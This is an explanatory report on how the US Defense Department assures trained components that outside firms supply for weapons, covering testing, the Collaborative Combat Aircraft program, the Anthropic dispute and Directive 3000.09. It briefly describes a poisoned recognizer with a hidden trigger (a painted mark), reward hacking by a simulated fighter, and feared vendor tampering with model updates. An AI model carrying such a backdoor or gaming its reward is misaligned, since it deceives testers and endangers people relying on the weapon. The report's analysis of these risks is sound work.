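# Assuring machine-learning components in weapons when the contractor did not train them

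## How a trained model comes to be inside a weapon

Weapons increasingly contain learned components, which are parts whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Such a component might pick out vehicles in a camera image or decide how a drone should maneuver. The firm that assembles the weapon often buys the component from a specialist, who may have started from a model that someone else trained for civilian purposes. The firm receives a large file of numbers, a program to run it and a description of what it does. Officials at the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, must then decide whether the finished weapon is safe and effective enough to field. Assurance is the evidence and argument behind that decision. For a bought-in model, companies that have no direct contract with the government hold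 much of the evidence.

The practice is recent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), drew on interviews with officials from more than 20 defense organizations and found that most of the Defense Department's AI for warfighting was still in development. The department was also having trouble fitting trained AI into existing weapons that were not designed for it. By the end of 2026 the Air Force was buying uncrewed fighters from two companies and looking separately for software to fly their missions.

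### The parties to the chain

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. In an invented example, the company that builds the munition has no image-recognition team, so it buys a vehicle recognizer from a subcontractor. The munition's builder is the integrator, the company that assembles a weapon from several suppliers' parts and delivers it to the government, usually as the prime contractor. The subcontractor downloaded a vision model that a research group had trained on millions of public photographs and released for anyone to use, then trained it further on several thousand government images of military vehicles. Engineers call the research group's work pretraining and the subcontractor's work fine-tuning. Both the group and the subcontractor are model developers, since the training each did shapes how the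 recognizer behaves.

In flight, the recognizer takes a frame from the munition's camera and returns a box around each vehicle, a label such as "tank" or "truck," and a score for how well the image fits the label. The operator can set the munition to wait for a person's confirmation before it dives, or to attack any vehicle of a chosen type inside a chosen area.

On the government's side, the program office buys the weapon and manages the contract. Portfolio managers sit above the program offices. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported at the start of July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Military testers try out the weapon before a unit in the field uses it. For the invented munition, knowledge of the recognizer would typically be divided as follows.

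| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Research group behind the base model | How it trained the model and on which photographs | That a weapon now contains the model |
| Subcontractor | Its own training runs, labels and discarded versions | Much of what went into the base model; how the munition's camera, flight path and fuze will behave together |
| Integrator | The weapon, and the recognizer's inputs, outputs and advertised accuracy | The training images, the labeling mistakes among them, the versions that failed |
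| Program office | The military need, and whatever the contract obliges the integrator to hand over | Whatever the contract leaves out |
| Testers | How the recognizer and the munition performed in their trials | Often, why they performed that way |
| Unit in the field | The terrain, the weather, the enemy's vehicles and decoys | How closely any of these resemble the training images |

Each time a model is sold, the buyer knows less than the seller about how it was trained. The soldiers who eventually use it know the battlefield, but they had no part in choosing the training images.

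Contracts determine how much of this the parties share. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats the contract as determining how much access the government has to a contractor's training data, and therefore how thoroughly anyone can check them. The government can easily get access to data it owns, such as the vehicle images in the example. A contractor's own data are harder to get, and synthetic data (images made by software rather than a camera) may be harder still, because contractors may regard them as valuable intellectual property. The department recommends two short documents as good practice. A model card describes what a model is for and where it is known to fail, and a data card records where the training data came from and what the developer did to them.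 The developer chooses how much detail to put in each, and the government's power to demand more depends on its data rights, which are its contractual rights to use, inspect and share a supplier's software and technical data.

A program office can also acquire a learned component without asking for one. The Department of Defense tells its testers that using AI is a design choice and should not be a requirement. For example, the office may ask for a munition that finds armored vehicles and leave the integrator to decide how it does so. Design changes during prototyping can add or remove a trained model, and the test plan then has to change too.

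### How a learned component differs from written code

Suppose the invented munition must not arm its warhead within 300 meters of the launcher. Programmers meet that requirement with a few lines of code that compare a distance with a limit. A reviewer can read those lines, and a tester can check the behavior at 299 and 301 meters. If someone edits the code later, comparing the two versions shows exactly which lines changed. Much of what people have called AI also works this way. Expert systems, for example, chain together if-then rules that humans wrote and can read, and the Department of Defense regards them as "just software" for testing purposes.

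The recognizer, by contrast, is trained on labeled images. Developers gather the images, and people mark each vehicle and attach the correct label. GAO's example was a submarine detector, which needs many labeled images of various submarines before it can identify one on its own. Before training, the developers set aside two groups of images, the validation set and the test set. The model begins as a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. A vision model may have hundreds of millions. A training program feeds in an image, compares the model's answer with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over all the training images, usually many times. The developers use the validation set to check progress during training and the test set, which plays no part in training, to measure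 the final result. Training produces a final list of parameter values.

Nobody can trace the requirement "recognize a tank" to specific parameters in a trained model. The parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, so a reviewer who reads them learns almost nothing about whether the model meets the requirement. The reviewer has to use the training data and tests to link the requirement to the component.

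The training data therefore determine much of what a written specification would determine for ordinary software, but without stating it explicitly. If most tanks in the government's images stood in open fields and most trucks stood on roads, the invented recognizer might rely on the road to tell them apart. It would score well on test images from the same collection and fail when a tank drove down a highway. More images of the same sort would not help. Matching the training images to what the weapon will usually meet is not always enough either. Many military systems have to work on very rare events, and the Department of Defense cautions that statistical representativeness may even be counterproductive for these systems. A collection that matches ordinary conditions will contain hardly any of the cases that matter most.

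Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks the new data does not cover. If the subcontractor adds 500 images of snow-covered tanks, the training program adjusts parameters that also help recognize trucks in the desert, so the new version may do better in snow and worse in sand. Changes to written software can have side effects too, but engineers can trace which functions call the altered lines. The Department of Defense states that every retraining on new data changes a model's performance, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and that nobody can generally predict the kind or size of the change. An update from the subcontractor is therefore in effect a new part, even when the file name and interface are unchanged.

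Learned components also tend to be brittle. A change in the input too small for a person to notice can sometimes flip the output. Engineers can use physics to predict where an aircraft's behavior will change abruptly near the speed of sound, but no theory lets them predict where most learned components will do the same.

### Recognizers, autonomy software and language models

"AI in weapons" covers components that do quite different jobs and go wrong in different ways.

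An image recognizer like the one in the munition is usually trained by supervised learning, the use of labeled examples described above. In principle, each output has a right answer, so testers can count the tanks the recognizer missed and the tractors it called tanks, and argue about how many of each are tolerable.

Autonomy software controls a vehicle. Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft in the air and carries out maneuvers, while mission autonomy decides what the aircraft should do next to accomplish its task. Either can be built without machine learning. The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy, in which people delegate a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of getting the task done. Where developers do train such software, they often use reinforcement learning. The model makes a long series of choices, commonly in a simulator, and receives a score for how well the attempt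 went, with no correct answer given for each choice. The characteristic failure is reward hacking, where the model learns behavior that scores highly in training but is useless in real operations. A simulated fighter that earns points for each second behind an opponent might learn to stay there and never shoot.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text. In planning and targeting, staff can use them to summarize reports, draft courses of action or suggest an order in which to consider targets. Such a model would usually run on a computer at a headquarters, and its output affects a strike when a person or program acts on it. These models are hard to test because people use them for purposes quite unlike those their developers trained them for. The Department of Defense notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers.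 Testers may therefore have to establish which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given task. In February 2025 the department described the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy," and left fuller guidance to later editions.

The hypothetical munition involves only a recognizer. A real weapon may combine a recognizer from one supplier with autonomy software from another, so the recognizer's mistakes become inputs to the autonomy software.

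### One firm's software in another firm's aircraft

The clearest public case of divided supply is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed fighters to fly alongside crewed ones. General Atomics builds one prototype, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the other, the YFQ-44A. DefenseScoop reported that General Atomics began flight tests in August 2025 and Anduril in October 2025.

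Both aircraft use mission software from outside suppliers. In February 2026 the Air Force named Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, as the supplier for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI as the supplier for Anduril's. The software connects to both aircraft through a government-owned set of standard interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which keeps the service from depending on any single vendor, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Later that month, Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that its software, Hivemind, had handled changes to the mission in midair and some initial operational behaviors during a first flight over the Mojave Desert.

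The integrator of the invented munition buys the recognizer itself. In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, the Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission software separately, while the aircraft makers remain responsible for integrating the two, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. An aircraft maker may therefore have to integrate software from a supplier whose contract is with the Air Force.

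That supplier may also be a rival. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, at least 150 of them by the end of the decade, and named six companies that may sell it mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received the first funding, for six months of further development. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force will then keep one or two of the three for another six months and choose one in summer 2027. Anduril is therefore competing for the software contract against Shield AI, whose Hivemind software Anduril's aircraft has been carrying, so Shield AI has a commercial reason not to show Anduril how it builds Hivemind.

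The Air Force can order licenses from any of the six firms over six years, and it will pay the full license fee only if the software gives its users a combat capability that suits their needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This arrangement gives vendors a strong reason to perform well, and it also makes software changes over an aircraft's life more likely. A standard interface ensures only that the new software will connect, so someone has to establish how the software behaves in a fight again for each vendor and each version.

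Flight testing has moved quickly since the contracts. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target, but the shot is a poor example of outside software at work because Anduril said that its own Lattice software took in the target's track, according to The War Zone's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. In early October the pilot of an F-22 took control of a YFQ-44A in flight, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Hivemind then flew several of the aircraft in formation and through tactics against opponents beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in November in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. On December 1, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*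 that the General Atomics aircraft had fired the same type of missile from its internal bay, again at a simulated target. The one serious setback came in April, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Its test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix.

The program shows how several companies can share responsibility for one aircraft's behavior, but it is weaker evidence about learned components. In their announcements, the Air Force and Shield AI describe what the mission software does but not how much of it came from training and how much programmers wrote by hand.

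### The vocabulary of testing

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A system can pass the first check and fail the second, and training makes it easy to cause this by accident. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the supplier for detecting a high share of attacks, the training process will penalize missed attacks heavily, and the model will learn to raise the alarm at the slightest sign. The sensor will meet its specification, but troops who repeatedly put on protective gear for false alarms will soon stop trusting it. The same could happen to the invented recognizer if its specification set a target for finding armored vehicles but no limit on misidentifying farm tractors.

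Verification and validation apply to training data as well as to the finished model. Verifying the data includes checking that the labels are correct, that there is enough data, and that nobody has deliberately corrupted it (data poisoning). Validating it means checking that the images cover the places, seasons and targets of the intended mission. Accreditation is a further step, an official decision that a model or dataset is acceptable for one specific use. Accreditation of the vehicle recognizer for daylight use in open country would not cover night attacks in a city.

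Most of the evidence comes from two phases of testing. During design, the contractor and the program office run developmental tests to find faults while they can still fix them. Later, before full fielding, independent military testers run operational tests, in which ordinary users operate the weapon under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing for the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

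Public statements sometimes blur the distinction between developmental and operational testing. The July live missile shot followed two planned stages, flights with inert missiles to check the aircraft's handling and then simulated trials of the data link between aircraft and weapon. Military personnel, government civilians and contractors worked on the test together, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* places it within developmental testing. In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees critical major weapon programs, said that such tests provide "operational validation." A successful shot of this kind is evidence that the parts work together, but it is not formal operational testing, which requires independent testers and ordinary users.

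Two department documents apply directly to weapons with learned components. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems and requires extra approval by top officials for some autonomous weapons. DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, governs the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

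## Five views of what counts as enough assurance

Nobody in the chain disputes that a weapon should be tested before troops depend on it. People differ over what else officials need when an outside company trained one of the weapon's parts. Some would rely on trials of the finished weapon, while others want records from the companies that trained the model. The Trump administration wants to field weapons sooner and fix faults found in use. The AI company Anthropic has argued that a developer should be able to rule out uses its model cannot handle, and Human Rights Watch would ban some weapons however well they performed in tests. A person can hold several of these views at once, and official documents often mix them.

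### Judging the finished weapon

Operational testers traditionally judge a weapon by how it performs in the hands of ordinary troops. A missile that hits its targets in a fair trial passes, regardless of which subcontractor supplied the seeker. For the invented munition, soldiers would operate it over a range with tanks, trucks, farm tractors and decoys, and testers would count the results.

Learned components strengthen the case for this tradition, since reviewers can judge a model's behavior far more easily than its parameters. Good training records would show that the subcontractor used well-labeled images, but not that the recognizer works with this camera, at this dive angle, with a tired operator watching the screen. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a recognizer may be accurate but so slow that the box it draws trails behind a moving truck. Testing the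 whole weapon also lets competitors keep their methods secret. The Air Force can learn whether an aircraft flies its mission without Shield AI showing Anduril how it builds its software.

The wording of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 suits this approach. The directive calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences, according to a critical review published that year by Human Rights Watch. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so a tampered component counts as one possible cause among others.

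Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, said his team drafted the current version to be adaptable to new technologies, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Adaptable drafting helps because a standard for what a weapon must do can outlast changes in how engineers build it. A rule written in 2023 around the records that image recognizers needed might have suited the language models of 2026 poorly. Horowitz also said he was less worried than others about a revision of the directive, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law, so he does not treat testing as sufficient.

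A Senate committee follows the same tradition in a bill that would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

The department already judges some outside models mainly by their behavior. Before a new version of Anthropic's language model Claude goes into operational use, cloud companies and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and baseline results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the department. Testing a weapon is harder than testing a model, because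 testers can fly only a limited number of sorties and have to guess which conditions will expose a fault.

### Demanding evidence from the supply chain

Suppose the test range for the invented munition has the same flaw as the training images, with tanks in fields and trucks on roads. A recognizer that uses the road to tell them apart will pass. A tester who had seen the training images would have known to put a tank on a road. Evidence about training is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about the weapon's performance, because it helps testers choose which trials to run when the number is limited.

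Deliberate tampering strengthens the argument. An attacker who can alter the training data may teach a recognizer to ignore any vehicle with a particular painted mark and to behave normally otherwise. Testers who do not know the mark are very unlikely to try it. They would have to ask who handled the data and the base model, and those people work for companies that may never have dealt with the government.

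Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has made this case against commercial base models. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that putting such models into military systems gives attackers more ways into those systems and the infrastructure around them. It also warns that commercial models contain personal data that can be used for surveillance and targeting, including by adversaries. It concludes that military AI may have to be kept entirely separate from commercial base models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, argues that AI companies have replaced the established methods of safety engineering with looser ones. Engineers of nuclear and defense systems have long had to show that risk stays below a set threshold, and Khlaaf and Myers West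 see no reason to exempt a base model because it is new or because a rival country may be moving quickly.

The government has made a similar argument about what tests can miss. The department defended its measures against Anthropic by telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company might one day supply an updated model that it had "poisoned." The court observed that the department's record did not explain why its own testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. The department also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If its testers cannot rule out tampering by one supplier, they have the same difficulty with every supplier whose training they have not seen.

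This view would exclude many useful models. Some developers may refuse to share their training data, and a group that releases a model for free may have kept few records. Khlaaf and her colleagues think a secure system may require giving up some commercial models. That would be hard for a program office that needs a vehicle recognizer next year, since it might have to pay someone to train one from scratch. A less drastic option is to build an assurance case, a structured argument that draws on both trials and training records, and to allow the weapon fewer uses where the records are missing.

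### Fielding early and correcting in use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in a January 9, 2026, memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment usually means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.) Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed.

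The strategy also calls for models to be replaced continually. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He wants operators to try AI tools in the field, return feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Some of the seven flagship projects are closely related to weapons. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network covers AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the steps that lead to a strike. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years.

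The humanitarian argument for speed is that delay also gets people killed. A unit without a working recognizer may lose soldiers to vehicles it failed to find, or may use a cruder weapon that kills more bystanders. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also called National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, President Trump wrote on June 5, 2026, that AI can protect American troops and enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians. He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI's adoption. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also emphasized that the department has historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026).

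There is also a good technical argument for fielding the weapon before the test set is complete. Test ranges and training images can't include everything the weapon will meet on the next battlefield, such as a new enemy decoy, and an army can collect the missing images only by fielding the weapon. If the army in the invented example fielded a small batch of munitions and required an operator to confirm each target, it could save the frames in which the recognizer was wrong and send them to the subcontractor for retraining.

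Trump's memorandum presents speed and testing as compatible. It aims to speed up the use of AI for national security while keeping the constitutional chain of command intact, and it has four pillars. Under "adoption," agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Under "adaptation," they adapt commercial or open-source technology, and build or customize their own where security or the mission rules that out. "Assurance" requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, backed by rigorous testing. "Accountability" leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and civil liberties. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review and ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Testing is more prominent here than in Hegseth's strategy, which mainly treats it as a process to speed up.

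Correction in use depends on somebody noticing the error. A loitering munition destroys itself, so if it hits a tractor behind enemy lines, the operator may never find out. Corrections can also introduce new faults, and an office that takes every new model within 30 days of release has at most a few weeks to find them, unless the vendor provides early access. Under its older approach, which it calls Responsible AI, the department treated caution as a way to move faster. According to an October 2026 GAO report, the department reasoned in its 2022 plan that people adopt a tool sooner when they have grounds to trust it. By February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI, so the choice between these approaches affects many projects besides weapons.

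Neither Hegseth nor Trump has publicly estimated how many people would die because of a delay, and the record of recent operations does not provide an estimate. According to NOTUS, Claude helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In the war's early days the United States also struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because it used outdated data. Better testing of a model might not have prevented an error in the data, and nobody has shown how many people the faster targeting saved or killed.

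### Letting the developer keep limits on use

A company that trains a model sees it fail many times before anyone buys it. On this view, the company should be able to exclude uses for which it knows the model is unreliable, much as an engine maker publishes a maximum operating temperature. Anthropic took this position with the department in 2025 and 2026, and the resulting dispute has produced a long court record. The dispute concerned language models more than recognizers in munitions, but the same question arises for any component a contractor buys.

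American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department did not regard these exclusions as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

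The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to military and civilian staff. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and to allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Then, in his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

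Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the exclusions partly on technical grounds. In an email on January 15, he told Michael that they came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

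Anthropic refused on February 26, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two exclusions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that partially autonomous weapons are vital to the defense of democracy and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical. But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. Amodei's argument about weapons is the one that bears on assurance, because his objection to mass surveillance rested more on civil liberties and gaps in the law.

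The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Hegseth also announced that day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on March 3, and the company received notice on March 4. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors.

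#### The government's reply

The department answered that the government decides which lawful uses to make of what it buys. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The department refused to promise Anthropic that it would avoid the disputed uses, though it said it did not want them. According to DW, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

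The serious argument for that refusal is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has similar power over a software vendor. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or to put conditions on access, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic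 replied publicly that it had never sought a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

Trump later made the government's position general policy. The White House memorandum of June 5 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. To the extent the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and this extends to subcontractors. Trump did not define what counts as being able to prevent use, so it is unclear whether a restriction that a developer could enforce only by suing would qualify.

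#### The courts

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, but the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to block the measures for now, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The appeals judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

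The statute in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In the final ruling on August 27, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. Largely unchallenged technical evidence showed that once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and that the model does not change on its own. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but the department later dropped that claim and argued that the danger lay in future updates.

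The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the court voted two to one to let the department continue removing Claude from its systems and bar the model from defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for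 refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, judging by three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive.

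Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Lin accepted that the department may pick any AI vendor, and Amodei had said the same. Evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with the model. Developers that release their models to anyone, like the research group in the munition example, have even less control over their use.

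The knowledge that led a developer to limit its model's use may be the most useful thing it can contribute to assurance. An integrator that learns where a model fails, and on which tests, can check the finding and design around the failure, whether or not the developer keeps the right to refuse a use. That right still has some value, because it gives a buyer who wants to ignore the developer's warning a reason to answer it first.

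### Banning weapons that no test could justify

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Testers can partly measure compliance with the first duty by counting how often a recognizer confuses a tank with a tractor. The second is much harder to test because there are no agreed right answers. Whether destroying a tank justifies the risk to a family in the next house depends on what the tank is doing, what else the attacker could do and what the commander is trying to achieve, so nobody can write in advance the specification that verification needs.

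In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch called human judgment essential to complying with this law. Together with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it called for bans on weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but rules would require meaningful human control over them. More than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross said a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions was needed, while the United States opposed negotiating one and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

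The review also criticized the directive's reliance on testing. The 2012 version aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures, whereas the 2023 version uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" six times. In the newer version, minimizing failures also does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never attacking. Human Rights Watch responded that never attacking may be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. But it allowed that there may be good reason for the directive's lighter treatment of defensive systems that shoot down incoming objects with very little time to react.

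Under these proposals, the invented munition might stay legal in the mode that requires a person to confirm the target, if that person had enough time and information to judge. The mode that attacks any vehicle of a chosen type inside a chosen area would be harder to defend, and neither a better recognizer nor knowing exactly who trained it would settle whether that mode was legal.

Some soldiers reach a similar conclusion from experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and he authorized fire on what proved to be the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He limits this claim to close combat on the ground, where people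 hide, improvise and live among civilians, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

His story can also support the case against a ban. A person had good information, exercised judgment and was wrong. If a machine made fewer such errors, a ban would lead to deaths that the machine could have prevented. Supporters of a ban can answer that the law requires someone to weigh the harm and answer for the decision, as Ramos immediately did, and that a lower error rate does not meet that requirement.

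### Factual questions that divide the views

Part of the disagreement concerns authority and law. No experiment can show who should decide on the uses of a weapon, or whether the law allows a machine to weigh civilian lives. Other parts turn on facts that people could investigate:

- **Trials and combat.** How well do trials of a finished weapon predict its performance in war when the testers know nothing about how its learned component was trained? The better the prediction, the less reason there is to demand training records.
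- **The value of records.** How often do training records point to a fault that competent testers would otherwise have missed? If the answer is rarely, the demand for them may exclude good models for little benefit.
- **Tampering.** Can testers find a hidden fault in a model before it enters service? The department's case against Anthropic depends on the danger that they cannot.
- **Correction in use.** How soon do troops notice a model's errors, and how often does an update introduce new ones? The case for early fielding also needs an estimate of the casualties that a delay causes.
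- **The developer's knowledge.** Does a developer know more about where its model fails in military tasks than testers who have tried it on those tasks? Anthropic knew Claude's training, and the department knew the missions.
- **Human control.** When a person confirms a target in seconds on the advice of a recognizer, how often does that person catch a mistake? If the answer is almost never, a confirmation button provides little of the judgment that the law requires.

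## Whether senior review under Directive 3000.09 reaches these weapons

Some weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three top Defense Department officials before formal development and again before fielding. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the last public version of Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for this senior review. Whether a weapon needs the review depends on what it does after an operator activates it, not on whether it has a learned component or which company trained that component.

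### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that will attack unless a supervising operator calls it off still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the weapon during its final approach, but the operator must decide what to attack.

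The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not mention artificial intelligence, yet it defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the current version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon built with older technology can therefore also be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says this was arguably true of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s.

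Several kinds of system fall outside the directive altogether. These are cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Four further classes fall under the directive's general rules but do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
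- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment and other objects, as opposed to people).
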